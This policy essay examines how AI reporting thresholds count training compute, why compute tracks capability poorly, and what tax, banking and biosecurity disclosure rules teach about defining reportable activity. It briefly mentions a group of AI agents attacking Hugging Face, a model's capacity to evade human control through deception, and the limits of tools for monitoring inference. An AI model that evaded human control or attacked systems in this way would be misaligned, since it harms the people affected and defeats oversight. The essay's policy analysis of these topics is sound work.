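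| Discarded versions and experiments | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | No separate rule | Leave out | Count |

The choice of which compute to count can decide whether a model is reportable. The second model in the earlier example is at 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and reinforcement learning might add 1.5 × 10^24. If the first model generated a trillion tokens of the second's training text, that would add 2 × 10^24, since generating text needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token. Abandoned versions might have used another 3 × 10^24.

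The model stays below the EU line if only pre-training counts. Under the Commission's rules its total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above that line. Under Casper and colleagues' rules the company must also add the abandoned versions and the 1.2 × 10^26 that went into training the first model. That brings the total to about 1.35 × 10^26, which exceeds the American thresholds too. The choice of counting rules can therefore change the same model's total by up to a factor of fifteen.

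Erben and colleagues' approach gives 1.03 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. But it would also let developers leave minor techniques out of detailed tracking if these together make up less than 20% of the total. Reinforcement learning is about 15% of the total in this example, so the company could omit it and fall below the threshold. Erben and colleagues consider such errors tolerable because the thresholds are meant to separate models by factors of ten. That is reasonable for most models, but it gives little help to a company or an official dealing with a model near the threshold.

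Counting only the compute used to update a model's parameters would sometimes miss nearly all of the compute used in training. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move in its practice games and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count the search, since the moves were useful mainly to the program that produced them. Reinforcement learning for language models is similar in that the model generates many attempts and then learns from their scores.

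Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to defend their wide count. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, but that figure left out the stronger reasoning model from which V3 had learned. Casper and colleagues think the Frontier Model Forum's exclusions would encourage companies to shift work into whatever the rules exempt. The Forum leaves out repeated calculations because they save memory without making the model better, which seems right if the aim is to measure capability. Leaving out the teacher model is harder to justify on that ground, since the student's abilities come largely from it.

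Counting a teacher model's compute toward its students' totals creates a different problem. One large teacher can train dozens of small students, and each would have the teacher's full compute added to its total. A tutoring app's model could become reportable because a frontier model once wrote its training exercises. The Commission's exclusion of teacher compute avoids that result and does little harm if the teacher is reportable. But a teacher that the company keeps for internal use and never places on the EU market may not be reportable.

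To avoid discouraging safety work, Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer gives a justification that auditors can check. Erben and colleagues oppose an exemption because techniques that make a model safer often make it more capable. If crossing the threshold leads only to a report, developers have little incentive to cut back on safety training, and the simpler rule without an exemption looks better.

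California's statute counts compute from the original run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, which resolves the main question about ordinary post-training. It does not mention synthetic data or teacher models, so a developer that relies heavily on distillation has to decide for itself what belongs in the original run.

Detailed counting rules are hard for outsiders to verify. A cloud provider, for example, can estimate total hardware use without seeing how the model works, but cannot tell which operations went into evaluation and which into training. Separating them requires the developer's own account of its architecture, data and methods. Rules that more closely follow what makes a model capable therefore depend more on the developer's account. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based measurement and advise against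 rules that exclude particular techniques.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler describe a trade-off between measures that are easy to obtain and measures that follow risk closely, and they propose matching each kind to suitable requirements. Compute is easy to measure but tracks risk only crudely, so they would use it to trigger requirements that place little burden on developers, such as notification and testing. The test results can then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full ecological risk assessment.

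A reporting duty is well within what they recommend, and compute is a suitable basis for one. A developer knows the compute figure before training, while it can still strengthen its security against theft of the model. The figure is also fairly hard to manipulate, because a developer that cuts compute while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model. But a developer could lower its score on a particular benchmark without losing much of value.

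Compute thresholds also exempt most of the industry. Heim and Koessler estimate, using an optimistic rental price for chips, that the hardware for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and a run of 10^26 about $70 million. Few universities or start-ups could afford the larger run. A well-funded small company could already afford the smaller one, and the computing performance a dollar buys had been doubling roughly every two years. The argument that thresholds affect only the richest developers is therefore much stronger for the American threshold of 10^26 than for the European threshold of 10^25.

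Outsiders may not always be able to verify how much compute a developer used. Cloud providers hold records that could reveal the scale of a run, but Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the EU AI Act gives the authorities a right to them. If a company trains a model in its own data centres, no cloud provider has these records. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring both a hardware-based and a formula-based estimate of compute, investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute, and protecting employees who report violations. These measures could expose false reports, but they would need staff and legal powers that a threshold alone does not provide.

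### Where compute and capability come apart

More compute reduces a model's error in predicting text, lower error usually brings greater capabilities, and greater capabilities may bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler consider all three relationships imperfect and call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

The first step, from more compute to lower prediction error, has the best support. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which larger training runs were associated with lower prediction error. Compute only weakly predicts average performance across many tests, and it predicts performance on a single task poorly. This is a problem for a rule concerned with a few specific abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design a pathogen.

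Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made one of the earliest detailed cases against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. In a primer that draws on the essay, Cohere argues that better data, fine-tuning and new architectures can each improve a model without more compute. It points out that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than twenty times as many parameters.

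The comparison is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems, because compute depends on training data as well as parameters. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Falcon took roughly five times as much compute as Meta's model, rather than twenty. Falcon was also older, so the example mostly shows that training became more efficient over time. Those efficiency gains still weaken a fixed threshold, since models just below it become more capable each year.

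Cohere also argued that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, so regulators might overlook present risks. In the same month, July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with nearly four times as much compute as the EU threshold. Cohere develops models itself, so it had an interest in the argument, though this does not affect its technical points.

The more serious evidence concerns post-training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, analyzed it with policy staff from Google DeepMind, another company that the thresholds affect. They write that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU AI Act. Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to improve how a model works through problems, has since produced large gains with little compute. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of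 difficult science questions, while its reasoning model o1 scored 77%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%.

Epoch AI estimates that this extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI has not said how much compute o1 used, or confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

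A sum of operations treats all of them as equal, so it cannot reflect this difference. Heim and Koessler cite earlier estimates that post-training improvements give the same benefit as 5 to 20 times more training compute. The American threshold is only ten times the EU threshold, so a model below the EU threshold with excellent post-training could match one above the American threshold with little.

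Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Synthetic data can weaken the link as much. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took computation equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget, and the text came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. Developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used models to create practice environments with tools, tasks and scoring rules. Some of the computation behind such a system may be missing from the developer's total, even when the rules nominally cover synthetic data.

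The policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan concluded from similar developments in 2025 that a rule should apply to companies rather than models. Epoch AI's conclusion is milder. It expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the developers that spend the most on compute, and thinks thresholds can still show which models deserve a closer look, even though they don't measure what a model can do.

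A compute threshold will probably identify the companies at the frontier for some time yet. In all the language-model examples here, the gains came from training a strong model further or from learning from one, and somebody had to produce that strong model with a large run. Small models with specialised training can do well on one test. For example, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% on school mathematics problems after a little extra training. But Erben and colleagues note that such models appear to lack the flexibility of larger ones across subjects. A compute threshold is much less likely to identify every important model the frontier companies train, especially a distilled model that inherits dangerous skills or a model prepared for autonomous research by a modest run.

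### How many models cross each line

Public counts of models above compute thresholds are old and incomplete, since few developers report their training compute. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that at least 201 models were above the EU's lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, in mid-2025, and that another 126 might have been. That threshold is too low to single out frontier models, and the Commission uses it only to decide which models are general-purpose.

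Forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^25 FLOP have been too wide to be much use. Erben and colleagues projected the cumulative number at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. A small team could read 25 reports closely, but an authority would have to treat 2,007 as a database. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a time. They think the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

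No comparable figure exists for 10^26, but the trend in the largest runs gives a rough idea. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest runs would have grown from Llama 3.1's 3.8 × 10^25 in July 2024 to between 6 × 10^26 and 10^27 by July 2026. If so, the leading developers are now well past the American threshold, and companies a year behind them are crossing it. The threshold would still be selective, but less so each year unless someone had the power to change it.

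It is unclear whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. As training becomes more efficient, a given level of capability needs less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But a lower threshold would also cover many old models that society has lived with for years. Raising it keeps reports few and focused on the newest models, but capabilities that once justified a report go unreported as they come to need less compute. Legislators have to decide whether reporting is meant to track the most advanced models or particular dangers, because a single compute threshold cannot do both for long.

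### Computation after training

All the thresholds in force measure training compute. Running a finished model (inference) also takes compute, and using more of it can improve the results. The model can reason for longer, attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or work as an agent that uses tools and checks what happened.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, preprint, September 2026) surveyed the EU AI Act, the revoked Executive Order 14110 and Britain's non-statutory code of practice, and found that none attaches an obligation to inference. The survey is small and leaves out the American states. California's law comes closer, because its larger developers must file quarterly summaries on internal use, which is in substance a duty about inference. But the law still fits the pattern, since only companies that have crossed the training threshold have to file them.

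Some inference counts under the Commission's guidelines. If a model generates private training data, the compute it uses is added to the total for the model trained on that data. A company whose agents spend a month producing exercises for a new model must therefore include that compute. If the same agents spend the month designing better training methods, the guidelines exclude it, because they leave out compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it. It is unclear how that exclusion applies when another AI system does the learning instead of a person, and this may be the most important question the counting rules leave open for automated AI research.

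Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately may need only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the ratio surely varies by task. Repeated attempts help most where something can check the answers, as in mathematics or programming. Finding a working software exploit is one such task, so the gap is relevant to reporting even if the hundredfold figure is too high.

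A second threshold for inference compute would be a weak remedy, as a rough calculation based on the attack on Hugging Face shows. The attack involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents over three days. If each agent ran on a model with 1 trillion active parameters and produced 50 tokens a second continuously, the whole group would have used about 3 × 10^22 operations, at two operations per parameter per token. Allowing ten times as much for the text that the agents had to read gives 3 × 10^23.

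If an ordinary chatbot ran on the same model and wrote 2,000 tokens a day for each of 100 million users, it would use 4 × 10^23 operations a day, more than the entire attack used even on the higher estimate. Any inference threshold low enough to have covered the agents would therefore cover every popular chatbot within a day.

Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference by whether the technology exists. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but none of the twenty would be adequate against a state-level operator determined to defeat it. Monitoring individual requests also raises privacy problems that counting the operations in a training run does not.

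## What happened when tax, banking and biosecurity rules defined reportable activity by its features?

Counting operations cannot distinguish a popular chatbot from a group of autonomous agents, so a legislature that wants reports on the agents has to describe how they differ. Tax authorities have been writing such descriptions for more than forty years, while other people have made a living finding ways around them. Some of the descriptions worked, but governments had to abandon others.

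### How a hallmark works

Suppose an accounting firm invents a way for companies to create a loss on paper and set it against their profits. It offers the method to fifty clients, who each promise to keep the details secret and agree to pay the firm a fifth of the tax saved. Nobody knows whether a court would accept the scheme. Under a mandatory disclosure rule the firm must report it anyway, because the secrecy clause and the fee are both hallmarks, the features that make a scheme reportable. In many countries the tax authority then issues a reference number, which the clients put on their tax returns.

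Reporting a tax scheme is not an admission of wrongdoing, and it does not make the scheme acceptable. The OECD's 2015 Action 12 report, the main international guidance on mandatory disclosure rules, recommends that countries state this explicitly in law, according to EY's *OECD releases final report on mandatory disclosure rules under Action 12* (2015).

Action 12 recommends a mixture of generic and specific hallmarks. Generic hallmarks describe how an adviser sells a scheme, such as demanding confidentiality, charging a fee that depends on the tax saved, or offering a standardised product that needs little tailoring for each client. Specific hallmarks describe what the scheme does, such as converting income into a more lightly taxed form or trading with a company in a low-tax country. Specific hallmarks can only be written for techniques that officials already know about, while generic hallmarks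 can also cover techniques that nobody in government has seen. This is because an adviser who charges by the tax saved and insists on secrecy is probably selling a way to reduce tax, whatever technique the scheme uses.

On their own, hallmarks would cover a lot of ordinary business, since many commercial contracts are confidential. Many countries therefore add a *main benefit test*, which makes a scheme reportable only if a tax advantage is, or might be expected to be, its main benefit or one of its main benefits. AOTCA, a federation of tax advisers' bodies in Asia and Oceania, explained in comments on the OECD's draft that the test compares the value of the expected tax advantage with any other likely benefits. The paper-loss scheme would meet the test if it saved £2 million in tax and earned £10,000 from trading, but a warehouse move that saved £2 million in transport costs and £50,000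 in tax would not. AOTCA wanted a threshold like this because over-reporting costs everyone money and makes each report less useful to the authority.

The OECD thought the test would keep the number of reports manageable, but advised against using it for cross-border schemes because officials in one country may be unable to tell whether someone has gained a tax advantage in another. For those schemes, it relied on hallmarks narrow enough not to need such a test.

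Action 12 also left each country to decide whether a hallmark depends on facts or on a hypothetical. A factual confidentiality hallmark applies if the contract has a secrecy clause, while a hypothetical one applies if the scheme is so new that its designer would have wanted secrecy, whatever the contract says. An adviser can't avoid the hypothetical test by deleting a clause, but has to guess what an imaginary adviser would have wanted. The International Chamber of Commerce strongly objected to hypothetical tests, especially for fees (ICC (2015)).

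### The American rules from 1984 to 2003

*The Expansion and Internationalization of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Noked, Marcone and Tsang, 2022) describes the first American rule, which used a formula. In 1984 Congress required organisers to register any investment if, at the end of any of its first five years, the expected deductions plus twice the tax credits exceeded twice the cash invested. Its example is a partnership that buys an office building with a mortgage. If investors have put in $200,000 and the partnership has $1.4 million of interest and other expenses in a year, the ratio of deductions to cash is seven, so the organisers would have to register it.

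Buyers normally borrow most of the price of an office building, so the formula covered many investments that had nothing to do with tax avoidance. The Treasury exempted some lower-risk types as early as August 1984. The reports were of limited use. In 1988 congressional auditors visited three tax districts and found that officials had completed 20 investigations of registered shelters and penalised none for abuse. Staff blamed the registration form, which didn't ask for the prospectus or other documents that would have let them judge a shelter's purpose.

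The market for mass-sold shelters collapsed after 1986, and registration may have helped by showing the Treasury which loopholes promoters were using. Congress closed several of them in the Tax Reform Act of 1986, two years after registration began. But the same act also limited investors' use of paper losses against their other income, and some analysts think this limit caused most of the collapse. Noked and colleagues cannot separate the effect of registration from that of the limit.

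By the late 1990s the problem had moved to large companies, at an estimated cost of $10 billion a year. In 2000 the Treasury added a separate rule for corporations, based on a list of characteristics. The older registration rules, with their formula, stayed in force until Congress repealed them in 2004. As Martin (2000), in *IRS Moves Against “Tax Products”*, explains, a corporation had to report a transaction that had any two of six characteristics:

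- The corporation took part under conditions of confidentiality.
- It had contractual protection if the tax benefits failed, such as a refund of fees.
- Its advisers expected more than $100,000 in fees that depended on the deal closing.
- The tax treatment differed from the treatment in the company's accounts by more than $5 million in a year.
- Another party had a different tax position, for example as a charity or a foreigner, and this produced benefits the corporation could not have had alone.
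- American and foreign authorities would classify a significant part of the transaction differently.

The expected tax saving also had to exceed $5 million in one year or $10 million in total. Transactions that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had named as abusive, called "listed transactions", were reportable without any of the six characteristics and at lower dollar thresholds. Deals in the ordinary course of business were exempt if the company would have done them regardless of tax or if experts had long accepted their tax treatment.

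Requiring two characteristics was a sensible way to reduce pointless reports, because each is common in honest business. But a promoter whose scheme had two could avoid reporting by removing one. The ordinary-course exception also depended on the company's own view of what was customary, and a company with an aggressive scheme had a strong incentive to call it customary.

The Treasury revised these temporary rules four times between August 2000 and October 2002. It extended them to individuals, partnerships and trusts, because wealthy people were also buying the schemes, and told companies that had been reading the rules narrowly to read them broadly. The last revision, in October 2002, dropped the requirement that a transaction have two characteristics, and the final rules of February 2003 kept this change. A transaction was now reportable if it fell into any one category, such as being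 confidential, having refundable fees or producing a loss above a set amount. Monetary limits in some categories replaced the second characteristic as a way to filter out transactions.

Canada later made the same change. Its earlier rules required two of three hallmarks, which Alvarez & Marsal's *Understanding Canada’s Enhanced Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (2025) lists as contingent fees, confidentiality and contractual protection. Since 2023 one has been enough, but the transaction must also be an "avoidance transaction", so the rule still includes a test of purpose. Action 12 also recommends requiring only one hallmark. Three sets of drafters have therefore chosen to require one hallmark rather than two, each with another filter to limit the number of reports.

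### "Substantially similar" transactions

People can avoid a list of named schemes by changing a scheme slightly. American tax rules address this by also making a transaction reportable if it is "the same as, or substantially similar to" a listed one. A transaction is substantially similar if it is expected to produce the same or similar tax consequences and either resembles the listed transaction in its facts or uses the same or a similar strategy. It can qualify even if it involves different kinds of entity or relies on different sections of the tax code. Under the regulation, the phrase must be interpreted broadly in favour of disclosure.

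The clause turns part of a precise rule back into a standard, so advisers may be unsure whether the rule covers a transaction. The IRS regulation for advisers lets them file a "protective" disclosure in that case, which reports the transaction without conceding that the rule applies. This spares honest advisers from having to guess and risk a penalty, but the IRS also receives more reports of transactions that did not need reporting.

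Promoters could avoid the confidentiality hallmark more easily. Martin reports that the accounting firms expected no difficulty with it. In response, the IRS offered not to treat a scheme as confidential, for registration purposes, if the promoter gave everyone it approached written permission to discuss every detail with anybody. A promoter that accepted avoided the hallmark, but rivals could then copy the scheme and officials were more likely to hear of it. Avoiding the hallmark therefore removed much of the secrecy that made it worth listing, which is a useful property for any reportable feature.

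### Categories that governments lost or withdrew

The IRS used to add schemes to its list quickly, by publishing a notice. In 2022 several courts held that the agency should first have published a proposal and considered public comments. One of them, a federal court in Tennessee, set aside a notice on "micro-captives", small insurance companies that a business owns and pays to insure itself. The IRS restored these to the list through a full regulation nearly three years after the ruling (*Internal Revenue Bulletin*, 2025). The courts objected to the procedure, not the definition, but the effect on reporting was the same as if they had rejected the definition. An AI statute that lets an agency add features to a list would need to specify the procedure for adding them.

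Another category failed because it covered too much. In January 2025 the IRS made certain transactions between related partners reportable, because partnerships can use them to shift the "basis" of an asset (roughly, its cost for tax purposes) to where it saves the most tax. Businesses complained that the rule covered ordinary dealings. In April the agency said it would withdraw the category and waive the penalties, and in March 2026 it formally proposed to do so.

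The IRS proposal, *Removal of Final Regulations Identifying Certain Partnership Related-Party Basis Adjustment Transactions* (2026), contains an unusually detailed estimate of what a feature-based definition costs. About 12,000 adjustments a year exceed the rule's monetary limits. The agency expected reports on 10,000 of them, because most taxpayers above the limit would rather file a form than pay someone to determine whether the remaining conditions applied. The conditions about related parties would therefore have excluded few adjustments, and the rule would have worked almost like a simple monetary threshold.

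| | Taxpayers | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per adjustment | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Hours per report | 21.5 | 14.5 |
| Cost per report | $4,089 | $2,759 |
| Cost per year | $102 million | $61 million |

The total comes to $163 million a year, or about $16,300 for each adjustment. The IRS concluded that this "likely exceeds the benefits", but it put no figure on the benefits. When the Treasury announced its campaign against basis shifting in 2024, it estimated that the measures could raise more than $50 billion over ten years. If that was roughly right, the reports would have covered their cost by helping to recover about 3% of the money. This comparison overstates the rule's benefit, because recovered tax is a transfer and not a gain to society as a whole, but it suggests that the decision depended on more than a comparison of monetary costs and benefits.

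### What Britain's rules achieved

Britain introduced its Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) rules in 2004. A scheme's promoter usually reports it within five days, and the user reports it if there is no promoter or the promoter fails to. Britain has published better figures on its rules than most countries have on theirs, and these figures give some idea of what such a regime can and cannot do.

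His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, gives each disclosed scheme a number. It issued 503 numbers in the first year and 607 in the second, according to HMRC's *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes*. The annual figure fell to 129 by 2011–12 and to 9 by 2014–15. Of the 2,468 numbers issued by April 2019, 45% came from the first two years.

The National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012) credits the disclosure regime with helping HMRC to close loopholes more quickly. By then HMRC had initiated 93 changes to tax law since 2004, against about 2,300 disclosed schemes, or one change for every 25. Many schemes used the same loophole, and HMRC believed it could defeat most of them in court, so the low ratio doesn't necessarily mean the regime worked poorly. The number of changes is also weak evidence of speed, and the auditors had better evidence that HMRC used the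 reports than that the reports helped it close loopholes faster.

The National Audit Office was much less positive about the wider aim. Although HMRC could learn about schemes promptly, the auditors found little evidence that it was preventing the sale of highly contrived ones to large numbers of people. Promoters had disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years, many of them variations designed to work around the revised law.

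After 2012 the number of disclosures fell steeply. HMRC presented this as a success, reporting that new marketed schemes had dropped from 116 in 2009–10 to 28 in 2013–14 (HMRC). These figures were counted differently from the scheme numbers above, but both series fell by more than three-quarters. Some of the fall was probably real, because Parliament had passed a general rule against abusive schemes in 2013 and HMRC was winning about 80% of its avoidance cases. But HMRC also worried in its *DOTAS VADR consultation 2014* (2014) that promoters were escaping disclosure. Parts of the regime applied only to new or novel products, and promoters could say that theirs were neither.

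From 2014 HMRC could require people who used a disclosed scheme to pay the disputed tax at once, without waiting for a court. Previously, a scheme number had done little more than identify the scheme. The change gave promoters a much stronger reason to argue that their schemes had no hallmark, at a time when officials were reading the falling number of disclosures as good news. The figures alone cannot show how much of the decline was concealment.

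Over twenty-two years, the duty to report tax avoidance schemes has gained most of the features of a ban, as HMRC has acquired more power over promoters who don't report. HMRC can now issue a number for a scheme that it suspects should have been disclosed (HMRC's *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes*). Since March 2026 it has been able to impose penalties itself instead of asking a tribunal (Orbitax's *UK HMRC United Kingdom Updates Guidance on Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes*). The bill that introduced this change also proposed to ban the promotion of schemes with no realistic prospect of success, according to LexisNexis' *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes*.

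DOTAS and the rules modelled on it also miss much of the money involved in tax avoidance. The BEPS Monitoring Group's *Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, a response to the OECD by campaigners for fairer corporate taxation, argues that such rules mainly affect smaller businesses and wealthy individuals, who buy standard schemes from promoters. Multinational companies generally use arrangements tailored to their own needs, even when the techniques are standard, so hallmarks based on marketing don't catch them.

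### The European Union's broader list

In 2018 the EU adopted DAC6, a directive on cross-border arrangements. Its preamble says that because aggressive tax planning keeps changing, it is more effective to list features that strongly suggest avoidance, called hallmarks, than to define avoidance itself. That reasoning applies well beyond tax. The hallmarks fall into five categories: marketing features, particular tax techniques, cross-border payments, attempts to hide accounts or owners, and the prices that companies in one group charge each other. The main benefit test applies to the first two categories and part of the third.

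DAC6 also expanded who must report. It covers any intermediary who could reasonably be expected to know of a reportable arrangement, including people who gave no tax advice. Noked and colleagues see a general shift here from narrow rules about specific shelters towards something closer to a standard, which relies more on generic hallmarks and a test of purpose.

| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
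|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Taxpayer and adviser | One category | With the tax return; for advisers, a month after the quarter ends |
| UK (DOTAS) | Promoter, otherwise user | One hallmark and main benefit test | 5 days for promoters |
| EU (DAC6) | Intermediary, otherwise taxpayer | One hallmark, some with main benefit test | 30 days |
| Canada | Taxpayer, adviser and promoter | Avoidance transaction and one of three hallmarks | 90 days |

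The EU's Court of Justice removed one part of DAC6 in 2022, when it ruled that governments could not make lawyers bound by professional secrecy notify the other intermediaries in a deal. In 2024 it rejected a broader challenge from Belgian tax advisers, who argued that the hallmarks and other central terms were too vague to support penalties. Britain, which had adopted the directive before leaving the EU, dropped most of the hallmarks at the end of 2020 and replaced the rest in March 2023 with rules on hidden accounts and owners.

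Most jurisdictions still have no hallmark rules. OECD's *BEPS Actions* counts 33 jurisdictions with mandatory disclosure rules in 2026, most of them in the EU, out of 146 in the international group it surveys.

### Cash: a fixed line and a duty to be suspicious

American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000. They must also report activity they suspect is criminal, usually when it involves $5,000 or more.

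The cash threshold is easy to apply, but a customer can avoid it by making two deposits of $6,000. Regulators responded by requiring banks to add together a customer's transactions on the same day. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to prevent a report, an offence called structuring. One early defendant, Waldemar Ratzlaf, owed $160,000 to a casino and bought cashier's cheques for just under $10,000 each from a series of banks. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Within the year, Congress changed the law so that prosecutors no longer had to prove this.

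The offence depends on a person's purpose, so someone can commit it with money earned honestly. The IRS sometimes seized the deposits of small businesses that kept them below $10,000. A 2017 review by the Treasury's inspector general found that most of the seizures it sampled involved money from legal sources, and Congress restricted the practice in 2019. A clause against splitting that carries a severe penalty can therefore do more harm than the reporting rule it protects.

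Inflation has also made many unremarkable transactions reportable. The $10,000 threshold dates from the early 1970s, when that sum bought what more than $70,000 buys now. Banks filed about 20.8 million cash reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau.

Banks also filed 4.6 million reports based on suspicion in the same year, even though those reports don't have that mechanical fault. A bank can be fined heavily for failing to report a criminal but normally pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer, so it files when in doubt. In the economist Előd Takáts's model of this "crying wolf" problem, raising the fines for missed reports can eventually leave the authority less informed, because important reports get lost among those filed only to avoid fines.

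### Biology: lists of agents and expected results

Research on dangerous pathogens resembles AI more than tax does, because a scientist can describe an experiment in advance without knowing what it will produce. It can also produce "dual-use" knowledge, meaning knowledge that is useful for both medicine and weapons.

Under the US government's 2012 biosecurity policy, a project needed special oversight if it used one of 15 named agents or toxins and could reasonably be expected to have one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. The first condition was simple to check, but it excluded even alarming experiments on pathogens that were not on the list.

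In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework that identified the most dangerous projects by their expected results, without a list of agents. It applied to work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced version of a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Only a handful of projects went through that review. Congressional auditors reported in 2023 that the department had set no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so researchers and funders had to decide for themselves. Few projects may have been reviewed because few such experiments took place, or because few scientists expected their own work to turn out dangerous.

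A 2024 policy used both methods, with a much longer list of agents for one category of research and a test of expected results for the other. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. His order also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined mainly by possible outcomes. The deadline passed in September without a new policy, and at the end of 2025 laboratories were still working with both the 2024 text and the order's broader definition.

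### What carries over to AI

Most generic hallmarks have no direct equivalent in AI, because they describe how a tax scheme is sold. A promoter writes contracts, sends them to strangers and charges a fee, and any of those strangers may talk to the authorities. American rules make the adviser and the taxpayer report separately, so a report from one can reveal that the other's is missing. A company that uses its own models to automate its own research has no client and no promoter. It resembles a multinational with a tailored tax arrangement, the kind of case that hallmark rules have been worst at covering.

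The main benefit test is even harder to transfer to AI. It works for tax because a tax saving is a legally defined sum of money that officials can weigh against a deal's other gains. The benefit of automated AI research is a better model, which a company expects whether the work is harmless or dangerous, so the test would not separate the two. A list of AI features would need either another filter, such as project size, or features narrow enough to work without one, as the OECD recommended for cross-border schemes.

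A tax authority can also recover from a bad definition more easily than an AI authority can. It can examine companies' annual returns and often collect the tax later with interest, but an AI authority cannot recall a model's weights once someone has copied them.

The practice of defining reportable activity by facts that somebody has already written down does transfer to AI. The secrecy clause and the contingent fee were in the contract before anyone knew whether the tax scheme worked. An AI developer's training plans and permission settings also exist before the results do. When a definition depends on predicting results, as in the pathogen policies, the people best placed to predict them are those who want the project to go ahead.

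## Which features could make an AI training run or deployment reportable?

A developer's training plans, permission settings and computer logs contain thousands of facts, most of them unrelated to danger, so a drafter needs a way to choose among them.

### Four tests for a feature

A feature can make an activity reportable only if someone can observe it before or during the activity. A developer chooses the data and tools for a training run in advance, so both qualify. The number of customers does not qualify for a training run, because a model has none until its release.

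The feature also needs to increase risk by making harm more likely, more severe, or harder for people to notice and stop. A feature that merely tends to accompany dangerous models isn't enough, because a developer can change it without reducing the danger.

The feature should be one that a developer can't drop to avoid reporting without losing something it values. A feature also qualifies if dropping it removes the danger, as when a company disconnects its agents from the internet to avoid filing a report.

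Finally, a person should be able to tell whether a training run or deployment has the feature without predicting harm. They can check an agent's permissions to see whether it can start training runs, but judging whether it could start a dangerous one requires a forecast, like those the pathogen policies relied on.

Few features pass all four tests easily. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that a definition built on layers of proxies, such as a compute threshold, can drift from its purpose. Permissions avoid part of this problem because they appear in a company's records and also determine what a system can damage.

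### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The revoked Executive Order 14110 used several checkable features in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". A model had to meet all five of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally used self-supervision, which means learning by predicting missing or later parts of the training data.
- It contained at least tens of billions of parameters.
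- It was applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

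A developer could check the data, the training method and the number of parameters against its plan. But these features describe nearly every large language model, so they do little to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Developers would find it hard to give up broad data and self-supervision, since a model's general ability depends on them. They could more easily reduce the parameter count, by training a smaller model on more text or distilling a larger one.

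Whether a model qualified therefore depended mostly on the condition about dangerous performance, which nobody could apply with confidence until the model existed. Even then, the words "could be easily modified" required a judgement about versions that nobody had built. Because the order joined its conditions with "and", the checkable features were necessary but could not make a model reportable on their own.

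Whether a definition joins its criteria with "or" or "and" affects which models it covers, as in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the bill's May 2024 version covered models above a compute threshold *or* with similar performance, so it would have included efficient models that used less compute. The final version covered models above the threshold *and* costing more than $100 million to train, so it would have excluded large runs as computing became cheaper.

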